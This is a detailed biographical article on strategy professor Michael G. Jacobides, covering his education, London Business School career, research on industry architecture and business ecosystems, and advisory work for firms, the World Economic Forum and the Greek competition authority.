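# Michael G. Jacobides: the career of a strategy scholar who writes on AI and Big Tech

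## Where did Michael Jacobides train, and what posts has he held?

Michael G. Jacobides is a Greek-born professor at London Business School who works on strategy, the study of why some firms do better than others and how they choose what to do. For most of his career he wrote about mortgage lenders, banks, car makers and computer firms, and the wider public knew him, if at all, as a commentator on the Greek debt crisis. He now writes about AI and about Big Tech, the largest digital companies, chiefly Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. He has advised the Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC), Greece's competition authority, on the digital economy. According to London Business School's profile, *Michael G Jacobides*, he also belongs to the AI Governance Alliance, which the World Economic Forum set up to bring companies, governments and researchers together on the rules for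 AI.

The most detailed record of Jacobides's career is the curriculum vitae he posted on his website (Jacobides, 2020). It is his own account and stops in August 2020.

### Athens and Wharton

Jacobides earned a bachelor's degree in economics, summa cum laude, from the University of Athens in 1992. His first two articles, written in Greek about venture capital, appeared in the bulletin of the Greek banks' association in 1991 and 1992. Around the same time, he did short traineeships in Paris at the drug company Sanofi and at Ernst & Young. He then did his national service in the army's Signal Corps and forecast cement demand for Titan, a Greek cement maker.

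He then studied at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, funded in part by a NATO science scholarship. He earned an MA in applied economics and managerial science in 1996 and a PhD in management in December 2000. His advisor was Sidney Winter, an economist best known for *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), written with Richard Nelson. The book treats firms as bundles of routines that change slowly while competition favours some over others.

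The thesis, Jacobides (2000), *Capabilities, transaction costs, information technology and profitability in the un-bundling mortgage banking*, is about why firms in an industry come to do more or fewer stages of the work themselves, and who profits when that changes. The number of successive stages of production a firm carries out itself, instead of buying from others, is called its vertical scope. Mortgages are a good example to study because one lender can find the borrower, approve the loan, fund it and collect the payments for decades, or four different firms can each take a stage. Over the preceding decades the industry had moved a long way towards separate firms.

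Economists already argued that a firm does work in-house when transaction costs are high. These are the costs of dealing through a market, such as finding partners and writing and enforcing contracts. Jacobides thought this explanation was incomplete because it left out capabilities, meaning what a firm can do well, which differs between firms and changes slowly.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a specialist can collect the payments on a loan for $70 a year, and arranging and policing the contract costs another $20, for a total of $90. A lender that would spend $100 doing the job itself should hand it over, while a lender that can do it for $80 should keep it. The transaction cost is $20 in both cases, so the lenders choose differently because their capabilities differ. The thesis calls the benefit that firms get from drawing on each other's strengths "gains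 from trade".

To study the question, Jacobides wrote a business history of the mortgage industry, used archives and interviews to examine how information technology was changing the cost of buying from outside, and built a computer simulation of an industry whose firms differed in ability at each stage. The last chapter used data to test whether capabilities or transaction risks better explained firms' choices, and found that capabilities explained far more. His work thus dealt with information technology from the beginning, though he studied its effect on lenders and not yet the technology industry itself.

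The education section of Jacobides's CV lists only Athens and Wharton. While a doctoral student at Wharton, he was a visiting scholar at Cambridge in 1996–97 and at Stanford in 1997–98, with $24,000 from Wharton towards the two stays. The profile *Michael G. Jacobides*, from the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), lists Cambridge and Stanford under "Education" beside his Wharton doctorate. London Business School also says he studied at both. That description is defensible, but he does not have a degree from either university.

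### London Business School and the Gordon chair

London Business School hired him in 2000 as an assistant professor of strategic and international management, and he has worked there since. The school gave him tenure (a permanent post) and promoted him to associate professor in 2007. He has held the Sir Donald Gordon Chair of Entrepreneurship and Innovation since 2009. In 2019 he also became Professor of Strategy, a title the school now lists as Professor of Strategy and Entrepreneurship.

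Jacobides held the Sir Donald Gordon chair for ten years before he became a full professor, although "chair" usually suggests that rank. A named chair is an academic post or title that a donor endows and usually names, and its holder need not be a full professor. London Business School's *Sir Donald Gordon donates two and a half million pound*, which announced the gift, gave Jacobides the title "Sir Donald Gordon Associate Professor". The school has other named chairs, including one that a former student and his wife endowed with £3 million, according to its *The Dawson Chair in Strategy and Entrepreneurship*.

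Sir Donald Gordon (1930–2019) was a South African businessman who made his fortune in insurance and property. He founded Liberty Life, which grew into one of South Africa's largest companies, co-founded the British insurer Abbey Life, and created the property company Liberty International in 1980. He gave London Business School £2.5 million. The school's obituary, *Sir Donald Gordon remembered*, dates the donation to 2010, but Jacobides dates his chair from 2009 and lists an inaugural address for it in September of that year. Such a specific entry is fairly strong evidence, so 2009 is probably right for the appointment, whenever the money arrived.

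Full professorship required a separate review, for which he wrote a long account of his work, Jacobides (2018), *Statement for Promotional Review*. He took twelve years to go from tenure to full professor, which is a long time. The statement mentions two projects that took up a good part of those years. A new course cut into his research for more than two years, and he spent three years building a database of American banks with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two more on the papers. He does not give these as reasons for the wait, though they probably account for some of it.

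### Visiting posts

Academics often spend a term or a year working with people at another university while keeping their own job. Jacobides has done this more than most.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | University of Cambridge, Judge Institute | Visiting scholar, during the doctorate |
| 1997–98 | Stanford University, economics department and business school | Visiting scholar, during the doctorate |
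| 2004–05 | Wharton School | Senior scholar |
| 2006–07 | Harvard Business School | Visiting scholar |
| 2007 | University of Paris-XI | Invited professor |
| 2008 | Singapore Management University | Distinguished scholar |
| 2010 | Bocconi University, Milan | Visiting scholar |
| 2012–13 | New York University, Stern School | Visiting scholar |
| From 2016 | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Visiting scholar |
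| 2017–18 | Imperial College London | Visiting associate professor |
| From 2017 | University of Cambridge, Judge Business School | Visiting research fellow |

He also worked at Wharton while finishing his doctorate, as a lecturer from 1998 and an adjunct assistant professor in 2000. From 2006 to 2011 he was a fellow of the Advanced Institute for Management Research, a British programme, with a public grant of £221,000 to study how profits move between the stages of an industry.

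The New York Fed and Cambridge posts had no end date in 2020, but both have probably ended since. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Michael G. Jacobides*, lists the New York Fed and his visiting work at Cambridge under "formerly". Jacobides's own website still describes the New York Fed post in the present tense, but such short biographies tend to go years without revision. London Business School's profile does not settle the question either, because its list of posts is undated and includes a World Economic Forum council on which, by his own account, he last sat in 2015.

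### Editing and teaching

Jacobides still seems to be co-editor of *Industrial and Corporate Change*, an academic journal about how firms, technologies and industries develop. It publishes much research in the tradition that Winter helped to found. Jacobides became an associate editor in 2006 and co-editor in 2015, and his school still described him as co-editor in August 2026. He also published an article in the journal in 2006, and in 2020 he was revising a paper on competition law for it. Colleagues have elected him to office in several scholarly associations, including as vice-president of the European Academy of Management from 2012 to 2014.

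The course that slowed his research was Managing Corporate Turnarounds, on rescuing companies in trouble. The school asked him to take it over in 2008, just after he got tenure, though he was, in his words, "neither interested in nor qualified to teach" the subject. The previous teacher had relied on stories from experience, which Jacobides could not do, so he read up on the subject, sat through the course and replaced nearly all of it. He wrote 14 new case studies for students to discuss in class. His subjects over the years have included the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, a London hospital and Vodafone's Turkish business.

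Jacobides calls the course the most popular elective in his department. It grew from two classes in 2008 to seven from 2013, of which he taught four, including one in Dubai. He also says the course drew him into the Greek crisis, where he thought he saw in a government the same failings he was teaching students to find in companies.

He still teaches turnarounds, but the rest of his timetable has changed. In 2018 his teaching on digital business, as far as his CV shows, came to little more than two sessions of a five-day executive course and some work for individual companies. His other degree elective is now Profit, Power and Fairness in the Digital Economy. He also directs two programmes for executives: Next Generation Digital Strategies, and a GenAI Masterclass that the school runs with the *Financial Times*. (GenAI is short for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer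 code.)

His role in the school's own AI work is less clear. The World Economic Forum lists him as Director for Engagement of London Business School's AI & Analytics Initiative, and says he leads a joint project with the Institute of Directors, a British association of company directors, on the effects of generative AI. The school's own profile of him does not mention the directorship, perhaps because he has given it up or because nobody has added it. "Engagement" in a business school generally means dealing with companies and the public, so the title does not show that he directs the initiative's research.

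### Awards and rankings

His biographies mention his place in Thinkers50 more often than any other honour. Thinkers50 is a ranking of management thinkers that a British firm of the same name publishes every two years. He entered it at number 49 in 2019 and appeared again in 2021, 2023 and 2025. London Business School's *LBS Professors feted in 2025 Thinkers50 Ranking* confirms the 2025 ranking. More than 5,000 people sent in nominations for the 2019 evaluation. The ranking is therefore a reasonable sign of how well managers and the business press know someone, but a much weaker sign of research quality.

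Thinkers50 hands out prizes at the same event, and its records of the 2019 strategy award conflict. Jacobides did not win, although the Thinkers50 biography of him credits him with the "Thinkers50 Strategy Award, 2019". The press release that Thinkers50 (2019) issued on the night names Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik as the recipients, for their book *Meltdown*. Thinkers50's *Distinguished Achievement Awards* has Jacobides on a shortlist of eight entries, with no runner-up marked. In his CV, Jacobides claims only to have been runner-up, which may well be true, but the shortlist does not confirm it.

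His more academic prizes include a best-paper award from the Sloan Foundation's industry studies programme in 2006 and a Theory-to-Practice Award from the Vienna University of Economics and Business and StrategieForum in 2018. The *California Management Review*, a journal that academics write for managers, gave him its best-paper award in 2023. His CV also lists many nominations and runner-up places, including one for best teacher on the school's executive MBA programmes in 2015.

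Citations are a better guide to whether other scholars use the work. Google Scholar counted 4,520 citations to it in October 2018 and 5,828 in August 2020. Web of Science, which covers a narrower set of publications, counted 1,299 and 1,499 in the same months.

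## What did he study before AI, and with whom?

For about two decades before he turned to AI, Jacobides studied how the firms in an industry divide the work and which of them make the money. He started with American mortgages, moved on to computers, cars and banks, and by 2018 was studying the firms that make apps for Apple's and Google's phones.

### How mortgage lending came apart

The mortgage lenders in Jacobides's thesis sell most of their loans to investors, often Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Collecting the payments, called servicing, is a separate business. Jacobides and Hitt (2001), in *Vertical Scope Revisited*, put the servicer's annual fee at 0.18% to 0.44% of the outstanding balance, or $360 to $880 on a $200,000 loan. Firms buy and sell the right to that income, so a lender can earn its money from making loans without ever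 collecting a payment.

In *Industry change through vertical disintegration*, Jacobides (2005) explained how the stages of lending became separate markets. Lenders first split the work between their own departments, which made it easier to pass loans from one stage to the next. They then began dealing with other firms because of the gains from trade described in the thesis. This required standard information about each loan, so that buyers could judge loans they had not made. Once loans were easy to hand over and the information was standard, new markets opened and specialists entered.

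Economists had usually taken transaction costs as given and asked how firms would respond. In Jacobides's account, the lenders wanted to trade, and they worked to lower those costs. Because he built this explanation from the history of one industry, the same history can't also be used to test it.

Once the market exists, a lender has to choose between making loans through its own branches and buying them from brokers. In his thesis, Jacobides had tested what drives this choice, and he returned to the question with Lorin Hitt, who taught information management at Wharton. The Mortgage Bankers Association let them analyse ten years of confidential reports from an average of 187 firms a year, which together made about 36% of American mortgage loans by volume.

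Transaction costs are hard to observe, so they used the type of loan as a stand-in. A broker who earns a commission when the loan closes has a reason to hide a borrower's problems. That is a bigger danger with risky loans, such as government-backed ones that are easy to qualify for, than with ordinary fixed-rate loans. The stand-in seemed to work, since lenders that made more of their risky loans in-house had fewer defaults on them, while making fixed-rate loans in-house made no difference to defaults.

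Lenders with riskier loans should therefore have done more of the work themselves, but on the whole they didn't. Jacobides and Hitt found that transaction costs explained only about 4% of the variation in how much lenders did in-house, while capabilities explained up to 30%.

Part of that gap may come from the measures. Loan type is a rough measure of transaction costs, and rough measures tend to understate effects. The capability measures were margins or income per loan at each stage, which depend on more than skill. The published version, *Losing sight of the forest for the trees* (Jacobides and Hitt, 2005), gives transaction costs a larger role, as a catalyst for the effect of capabilities. It also covers lenders that both make loans and buy them. For instance, a lender that is good at selling loans on but slow to open branches can fill its spare capacity with loans from brokers.

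Also in 2005, Sidney Winter, his former doctoral adviser, helped him turn the mortgage work into a general theory. As Jacobides describes it, capabilities and transaction costs shape each other over time. Firms that are good at one stage try to make trading easier. Easier trading lets them specialise, and specialists and firms that do everything learn different things. This changes which firms are good at what, and so which have a reason to trade.

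With Eugenia Cacciatori, Jacobides studied the British construction industry, where work had become so specialised that it did harm. Regulation and industry standards then made this specialisation hard to undo. Some firms saw an opportunity and offered to handle several stages at once.

Winter and Jacobides went back to mortgages after the financial crisis. In their 2010 paper "Survival of the Reckless", they argued that the way the industry had split up helped reckless lenders outcompete prudent ones. This affects how to interpret the study with Hitt, which found that lenders bought risky loans from outsiders even though bought-in loans defaulted more often. That is good evidence that transaction risks did not drive the lenders' choices, but it doesn't show that they were right to give those risks so little weight.

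### Industry architecture and bottlenecks

In 2006 Jacobides, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Mie Augier introduced the term "industry architecture" for the rules, roles and relationships that determine who does what in a sector, and so who earns what. If firms can change this architecture, they have a reason to fight over it.

Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier were revising a well-known argument by the economist David Teece. In 1986 Teece argued that inventors often lose out to other firms because the money tends to go to whoever controls the other things an invention needs, such as factories and distribution. Jacobides and his colleagues thought a firm could profit without owning those things if it encouraged many firms to work in the neighbouring stages and made its own stage the bottleneck, the scarce part that the others depend on.

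Suppose a £500 bicycle needs a frame and a set of gears. Twenty firms make good frames, but only one makes gears that riders want. The frame makers will undercut each other until they earn little more than their costs, and the gear maker can charge most of what is left. Better frames may even help the gear maker if they persuade more people to buy bicycles.

"Bottleneck" also has an engineering meaning. Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, use it for a component so scarce or so poor that it holds back the whole product, and they credit the 2006 paper among others. They add that bottlenecks affect who makes money. But if a dozen firms sell equally mediocre batteries, the battery may hold back an electric car without making any of them rich.

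Jacobides also wanted to show that technology does not dictate an industry's architecture. He compared construction and mortgage lending across rich countries and found that the countries organised the same work very differently, and that local laws and standards kept each arrangement in place. He and Alina Kudina then tested whether these differences matter to firms that expand abroad. According to Jacobides, firms did better in countries where their industry's architecture resembled the one at home.

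### Why computer makers lost out and carmakers didn't

The computer industry is the standard example of value migration, the movement of profit or market value from one part of a sector to another. Companies that once made most of a computer themselves began assembling computers from other firms' parts. Much of the value then moved to specialised suppliers, above all Intel, which made processors, and Microsoft, which made software.

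Jacobides studied the shift with Jennifer Tae, his doctoral student. They divided the American computer industry into segments, such as assemblers, chip makers and software developers, and measured what percentage of the industry's market capitalisation (the total value of its firms' shares) each segment held. They then looked at which conditions within a segment were associated with an increase in that percentage.

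Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, bottlenecks, and value dynamics along a sector*, found that a segment tended to take more of its industry's value when it had a "kingpin", a firm with superior capabilities. They identified kingpins by their high market capitalisation and their outsized part in the segment's research and development (R&D). How much a few firms dominated sales and how much the segment spent on R&D were less reliable guides.

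A kingpin makes its whole segment more valuable, so its direct rivals gain too, but the gap between it and them grows over time. A smaller chip maker might be better off because Intel has made processors the part of a computer that matters most, and still fall further behind Intel every year.

The study finds a correlation, and one of its measures is a little circular. A jump in Microsoft's share price makes Microsoft look more like a kingpin and also raises the software segment's share of the industry. The R&D measure is less circular, so it is better evidence that kingpins help to create bottlenecks.

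In the 1990s many people expected the car industry to change as the computer industry had. From 1997 to 2007 John Paul MacDuffie, a Wharton professor who had studied carmakers for three decades, and a team of researchers in seven countries interviewed managers and engineers at suppliers and at nine carmakers, including Ford, General Motors, Fiat, Hyundai and Toyota. Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) combined those records with 22 new interviews in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, which the *Strategic Management Journal* published in 2016. (OEMs, or original equipment manufacturers, are the carmakers.) They relied mainly on notes from the time, which was sensible because people who have backed a failed plan tend to remember having had doubts.

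Surprisingly, the carmakers pushed for the change, though they had the most to lose. They were behind Toyota on cost and quality, and investors disliked how much capital the companies tied up in factories. Consultants and academics pointed to the computer industry, where firms had combined outsourcing with modularity, which means dividing a product into parts that fit together in agreed ways, so that different firms can design them without much consultation. Suppliers would design and build whole sections of the car, such as the dashboard, and the carmakers could concentrate on what they did best. General Motors spun off its parts division as Delphi in 1999, and Ford did the same with Visteon a year later. Ford's chief executive wanted to turn the company into a consumer services business.

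Few of the enthusiasts paid much attention to what this arrangement had done to computer makers. Toyota was more careful, and one of its executives predicted in 1999 that competitors who adopted modules would "have quality problems as a result". Purchasing managers and engineers at other carmakers also had doubts, and they prevailed as the projects ran into trouble. Fiat had dropped its modularity strategy by 2001, and Ford quietly closed its Modularity Task Force in 2003, but outsourcing continued.

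Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons why the carmakers could change their minds when computer makers could not:

- Each carmaker kept its own designs for parts and refused to accept standard ones, so a supplier could not sell the same dashboard to everybody as Intel could sell the same chip.
- The law holds the carmaker responsible for safety and recalls, which forced it to keep the knowledge of how the whole car fits together.
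- Carmakers controlled the brand and the dealers, and so the contact with customers.
- A new model took four to six years, which left time for second thoughts.

Jacobides and MacDuffie had earlier calculated that carmakers held between 70% and more than 80% of their sector's value from 1984 to 2004. That share stayed fairly stable even though carmakers were handing more and more work to suppliers. Over the same years, value in computers shifted sharply from the assemblers to the specialists. Outsourcing alone therefore does not seem to reduce a firm's profits. The danger comes when the firm also gives up the standards, the customers or the knowledge of how the parts fit together.

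A comparison of only two industries can't show which of the four reasons mattered most. The carmakers' success may not have lasted. By 2018 Jacobides was writing that value was moving towards "mobility", which includes services such as ride-hailing, and that new digital firms were challenging the carmakers.

### Following the crowd in banking

The car and computer studies dealt with whole sectors. Jacobides returned to the choices of individual firms in work with Nicola Cetorelli and Samuel Stern of the New York Fed, using records of American banks that had started with a narrow focus and expanded into other businesses.

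They found in a 2021 paper that banks generally did worse after entering new lines of business, but that those entering a line related to their existing business benefited. What counted as related changed as the industry changed, and banks that moved towards the industry's new centre tended to outperform the rest. A companion study with Cetorelli found that the first banks to enter a new line did better than those that followed, and that the last to enter were worse off for doing so. It is hard to rule out that better-run banks simply spotted good opportunities sooner.

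### The theory of ecosystems

His best-known paper is about business ecosystems, which are groups of independent firms whose products are adapted to one another and worth more together. The word "ecosystem" was already widely used in business when he wrote it. The Chinese internet company Alibaba used the word 160 times in the prospectus for its 2014 share sale.

Jacobides wrote *Towards a theory of ecosystems* (2018) with Carmelo Cennamo, then at Bocconi University, and Annabelle Gawer, then at the University of Surrey. They tried to say when ecosystems form and how ecosystems differ from other ways of organising business. Cennamo and Gawer had both written on platforms, meaning products on which other firms build or through which different groups of users deal with one another. The academic search engine Scinapse counts 2,091 citations to the paper, while the University of Bath's research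 portal shows 91 for Jacobides and Tae. The databases differ, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

The theory starts with modularity, which lets firms work together without a boss. A lamp maker and a bulb maker don't need to talk to each other because both follow the same socket standard. But lamps and bulbs form only an ordinary market. In an ecosystem, firms also need a reason to stick together, and Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer find it in the kind of complements (things worth more together than apart) that the firms make.

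Some complements are generic. Making tea takes a teabag, a cup and boiling water, but any cup will do, so the firms that make these things don't need to coordinate. Coffee was much the same until Nespresso sold it in capsules that only work in machines specially designed for them, which firms such as Krups agreed to make. The coffee and the machine became non-generic complements, and their makers had a stake in each other's success.

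Non-generic complements come in two kinds, and a pair of products can be both. A complement is unique when one thing needs a particular other thing to work, or to work at its best. For example, an iPhone app is useless without Apple's operating system. The dependence is mostly one-way, because the phone works well without most apps.

Complements are supermodular when having more of one makes the other more valuable. A games console is worth more to its owner when there are more games for it. The idea has an exact form. Let V(a, b) be the value of having an amount a of one thing and b of the other. The two are supermodular if, for any larger amounts a′ and b′,

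V(a′, b′) − V(a, b′) ≥ V(a′, b) − V(a, b).

The condition is that adding more of one thing is worth at least as much when there is more of the other. For example, ten extra games for a console would meet it if they brought in £1 million when 100,000 people owned the console and £5 million when 500,000 did.

In this theory, an ecosystem is a set of firms tied together by non-generic complements that no single firm fully controls. Apple's App Store qualifies because Apple sets the same rules for every developer, but developers decide which apps to make and, within limits, what to charge. Toyota and its suppliers do not, because Toyota decides what it will buy, from whom and at what price.

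The theory also covers the balance of power within an ecosystem. Joining one usually takes money or effort that would be worth less elsewhere, such as the work of fitting an app to Apple's system. This investment gives members a reason to want the ecosystem to succeed, but it deters newcomers, so the firm at the centre has to treat members well while it is recruiting. Once its ecosystem dominates, Jacobides and colleagues write, "recruitment takes care of itself", and the division of profits may become more lopsided.

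### Is "ecosystem" a new idea?

Most of the ideas in this theory were old. Economists had studied complements since the nineteenth century, and strategy scholars already had theories of alliances, networks, supply chains and platforms. It is fair to ask whether "ecosystem" is just a fashionable name for these ideas.

Ron Adner, a strategy professor at Dartmouth College, had already complained that overlapping terms caused confusion. In *Ecosystem as Structure* (2017), he objected in particular to treating an ecosystem as a community of firms tied to a central company or platform. He found it hard to tell what this approach added to existing work on networks and platforms, and listed a 2015 draft by Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer as an example of it.

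Adner's own definition of an ecosystem is the arrangement of partners who have to work together to keep a promise to the customer. His example is a tyre called PAX, which Michelin designed to run for 125 miles after a puncture. An ordinary new tyre needs only a carmaker to adopt it, since any garage can already repair it. The PAX tyre clamped onto a special wheel, so garages had to buy new equipment to repair it. Michelin could win over every carmaker and still fail because of garages it had no direct dealings with. Adner thinks the word "ecosystem" is worth using only in cases like this, where a deal between two firms can fail because of a third.

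In the 2018 paper, Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer answered the charge of relabelling by narrowing the term "ecosystem". They excluded generic complements, which they wrote "require no special new label" because ordinary markets handle them well, and supply chains that one firm controls. They argued that the remaining cases shared a distinct way for firms to coordinate, with standard rules for each role, so that nobody has to negotiate a separate contract with every partner. They did not claim that theirs was the only valid definition, and accepted that a broader one like Adner's might be better for warning managers about partners they had overlooked.

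The two definitions agree more often than the dispute suggests. Both would count the garages, since equipment for PAX tyres can't be used for other tyres. Adner would leave out the electricity that runs a garage's machines because nobody has to change what they do to supply it, and Jacobides and his co-authors would leave it out because it is generic. The definitions seem to differ over control. If Toyota designed a car that required several suppliers to change how they worked together, Adner's definition could cover it, but the one from Jacobides and his co-authors would not.

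Jacobides and colleagues have a good but incomplete answer to the charge of relabelling. Ruling out teacups and Toyota gives "ecosystem" a meaning that "network" and "alliance" don't have. But their condition that no firm be fully in control is weak, because control comes in degrees. They themselves ask when a central firm's control becomes so one-sided that its ecosystem turns into a supply chain, and they leave the question to later research.

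## Which firms, governments and competition authorities has he advised?

Jacobides has worked with dozens of companies, several public bodies and one competition authority, the HCC, which he advised for free. His biographies tend to group these together. The World Economic Forum calls him an adviser to more than twenty companies, from Airbus to Huawei, "on strategy and executive development". That phrase could mean teaching a class of managers or helping a board choose a strategy. Companies normally pay for both, but only the second is advice about their own affairs.

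### Teaching managers and advising companies

Most of the companies on his CV are there because he taught their managers. London Business School runs courses for individual companies, and Jacobides taught on those for IBM, Nokia, Lufthansa, Rabobank and many others. He also taught for companies directly, and from 2002 to 2011 he directed a training programme for senior executives at the insurer Zurich. In his promotion statement, Jacobides says his teaching on the school's company courses had fallen from around 18 days to one by 2018, as policy work and research took up more of his time.

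His work for the bank Santander began as teaching and turned into something like advice. He first taught on a strategy and finance programme for its senior executives, which the school ran from 2010 to 2014. Between 2015 and 2017 he worked directly with Santander UK and built a course for the managers just below its executive committee. The managers learned how competition in banking was changing and worked on exercises on reshaping their own bank.

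Jacobides's 2018 work for the diamond company De Beers was closer to consulting. De Beers wanted a strategy for digital ecosystems, and he helped its chief strategy officer, the officer's team and their BCG consultants set out new options. He does not say what the options were or whether De Beers adopted any.

### BCG, Evolution Ltd and two AI companies

Jacobides began working with BCG in 2016 and became an academic adviser to the firm in November 2018. He works with the BCG Henderson Institute and the firm's Global Advantage consulting practice. In *Advisory*, he calls this a "non-exclusive relationship" that lets BCG and London Business School pool their research resources.

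In October 2018 Jacobides was negotiating access to data from a study of 31 ecosystems that BCG had done for its own use. He also expected BCG's consultants to do research under his guidance. In return, BCG would get joint publications and ideas it could use with clients. The BCG Henderson Institute lists articles from the collaboration up to January 2025, on subjects including generative AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Neither BCG's profile of him nor his own account mentions a fee.

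He consults for individual clients mainly through Evolution Ltd, a small firm specialising in digital ecosystems and AI. Coursalytics' *Michael Jacobides*, a course directory's copy of a later CV, dates his role as "Lead (Academic) Advisor" from 2019. That job title does not show whether he owns any of the company.

Evolution runs workshops for executives as well as longer strategy projects. According to Evolution Ltd's *Shaping Strategy in a Changing World*, it held a two-day session on ecosystems for the top 40 executives of the Belgian bank KBC. In a testimonial there, Meinrad Spenger, chief executive of the Spanish telecoms company MasMovil, says Jacobides helped the company work out which businesses outside telecoms to enter, and how. Because the testimonial is on the consultancy's own website, it is better evidence of the project's scope than of its success. Evolution also lists a collaboration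 with the government of Catalonia.

London Business School lists two further roles for Jacobides, at Evolver.ai and Aegis. He advises Evolver.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, that uses AI to improve other companies' operations, finance and compliance. The company was founded in 2024 and has 52 employees, according to Built In's *Evolver (evolver.ai)*.

Several companies are called Aegis, but this one seems to be Aegis IT Research, a cybersecurity firm that uses AI. The school lists him there as "NED and CSO". An NED is a non-executive director, who sits on the board but does not run the company. CSO probably stands for chief strategy officer, which is normally an executive job, so the combination is unusual. He may just advise the company on strategy as a board member.

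He has also sat on the advisory boards of several start-ups, including Wappier in Athens and Velocia in Toronto.

### The Greek crisis and other public work

In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates, so it turned to other European governments and the International Monetary Fund for loans. Jacobides and several economists at London Business School, including Richard Portes and Elias Papaioannou, organised closed meetings on the crisis in 2010, 2011 and 2014.

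The October 2011 meeting brought together IMF officials, bankers, lawyers, specialists in corporate turnarounds and current or former policymakers, including Greek ministers. A school fund and an anonymous donor contributed about £29,000 to the meeting and related work. Jacobides, Portes and Dimitri Vayanos of the London School of Economics then published a paper, "Greece: The Way Forward". Jacobides says the meetings helped to structure the debate between the two sides. That is plausible given who attended, but he does not cite a decision that the meetings changed.

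His next project, RedesignGreece, dealt with the public administration. It began with a conference in Athens in January 2012, for which the organisers raised £55,000. The following year Jacobides planned a scheme in which civil servants who wanted change would redesign their own offices with help from the private sector. An outside board would review the results, and awards would encourage officials to take part. He hoped this would get around resistance to reform from the top. Companies and foundations, including SAP and McKinsey, pledged €80,000, and the minister responsible for administrative reform, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, supported it. (Mitsotakis became prime minister in 2019.)

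The scheme stopped in 2014, before anyone could tell whether it worked, because of what Jacobides calls changes in the political scene. In his promotion statement he says it had formally started, but in his CV he says politics "did not allow it to materialize".

From 2011 to 2013 he also belonged to a European Union (EU) high-level group on innovation policy. The group wrote a report on growth and innovation for Herman Van Rompuy, then president of the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet.

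In London, Jacobides organised a series of breakfasts on the future of finance in 2011 and 2012 with the Industry and Parliament Trust, a charity that puts politicians in touch with business. The guests included bankers, members of both Houses of Parliament and Hector Sants, who ran the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator. When the series began, the Independent Commission on Banking was deciding what reforms to recommend after the financial crisis. Jacobides says the proceedings informed its deliberations and final report. Only the first breakfast, in May 2011, and a workshop that followed it could have contributed, because the second breakfast took place the day after the commission reported.

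His longest public involvement has been with the World Economic Forum. He sat on two of its councils on finance and investment between 2012 and 2015, and coordinated research for a project on alternative investments, such as private equity, that involved about 100 interviews and seven workshops. Some of this work was paid, and his CV records about $25,000 for him personally, $45,000 in research support and $15,000 for travel.

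In 2018 he became one of three academic leads of the Forum's working group on digital platforms and ecosystems. He wrote the group's 2019 white paper with Arun Sundararajan and Marshall Van Alstyne, two American scholars of the digital economy, with support from the consultancy Deloitte. He later joined the Forum's Metaverse Governance Working Group.

### The Greek competition authority and the ecosystem bill

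The Hellenic Competition Commission (HCC) investigates cartels, reviews mergers and can fine companies that abuse a dominant position. Ioannis Lianos, a professor of competition law at University College London, was its president from August 2019 to January 2024, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Ioannis Lianos*. Lianos and Jacobides were working together before the HCC announced a role for Jacobides. By June 2020, *Industrial and Corporate Change* had accepted their proposal for a paper on ecosystems and competition law.

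The Hellenic Competition Commission announced in November 2020 that it had appointed Jacobides as its adviser on the digital economy. Its English notice, *Digital Conference about Competition Law in Digital Economy* (2020), spells his name Michalis Iakovidis. He probably took up the post that autumn, since his August CV does not list it among his current positions. The World Economic Forum describes the work as pro bono.

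At the same time, the HCC set up a separate committee of academic advisers. It also held an online meeting with Greek digital companies and start-ups, where Jacobides and Lianos spoke and the companies described the problems they faced.

In January 2020, the Greek Government Gazette (2020) announced a committee to draft changes to Greece's competition law. It had to bring two EU directives into Greek law and propose ways to update the competition rules for the digital age. Lianos chaired the commission that prepared the eventual law. According to ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, Jacobides sat on a law commission on reforming Greece's competition rules in 2020, almost certainly the same body. He therefore had a formal part in the reform, but his membership does not show which provisions he worked on.

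The government published the bill for consultation on 6 August 2021. Its most unusual provision, Article 2A, would have prohibited the abuse of power in an ecosystem "of structural importance for competition". Competition law already prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position in a market. DLA Piper's *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021) explains that the new rule did not depend on dominance.

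Suppose a delivery app handles a quarter of Greece's online restaurant orders. That share would normally be too small to count as dominant, but many restaurants might still depend on the app to reach customers and have to accept its terms. Under Article 2A, the HCC could have considered the economic strength of the app's ecosystem, the users and data it controlled, and how much other firms needed it to reach the Greek market. It would also have had to consider the app's business model and any good reasons for its conduct. The rule would not have applied if users had at least four independent ecosystems as realistic alternatives.

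DLA Piper, a law firm, thought the number four might seem arbitrary because the government's impact assessment did not explain it. The firm also compared the rule with the EU's Digital Markets Act, then still a proposal, which sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do. The Greek rule would have let the HCC weigh the benefits of a company's conduct case by case, but companies would have found it harder to know beforehand what was legal.

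The bill's wording gives only weak support for the idea that Jacobides wrote the ecosystem rule. The bill defined an ecosystem partly as a network of largely interdependent activities by different firms serving the same users, which resembles his theory. But it also counted a platform that connects such activities, and it did not mention the non-generic complements that his 2018 paper with Cennamo and Gawer requires. A strict reading of that paper would have produced a narrower definition. The idea could just as easily have come from Lianos, who chaired the commission and was writing on the same subject.

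The Hellenic Competition Commission held an event on the subject that October, and Jacobides spoke immediately after Lianos, according to the commission's *Ecosystems & Competition Law* (2021). The two-week consultation on the bill had already ended.

The rule did not become law. The Greek Ministry of Development and Investments' bill was still titled *Εκσυγχρονισμός του δικαίου ανταγωνισμού για την ψηφιακή εποχή* ("Modernisation of competition law for the digital era") when it went to Parliament, but the contents list on the Hellenic Parliament website shows a new Article 1A in the chapter on infringements and no Article 2A. Article 1A covers a more traditional problem, firms that invite competitors to collude or signal their future prices to them.

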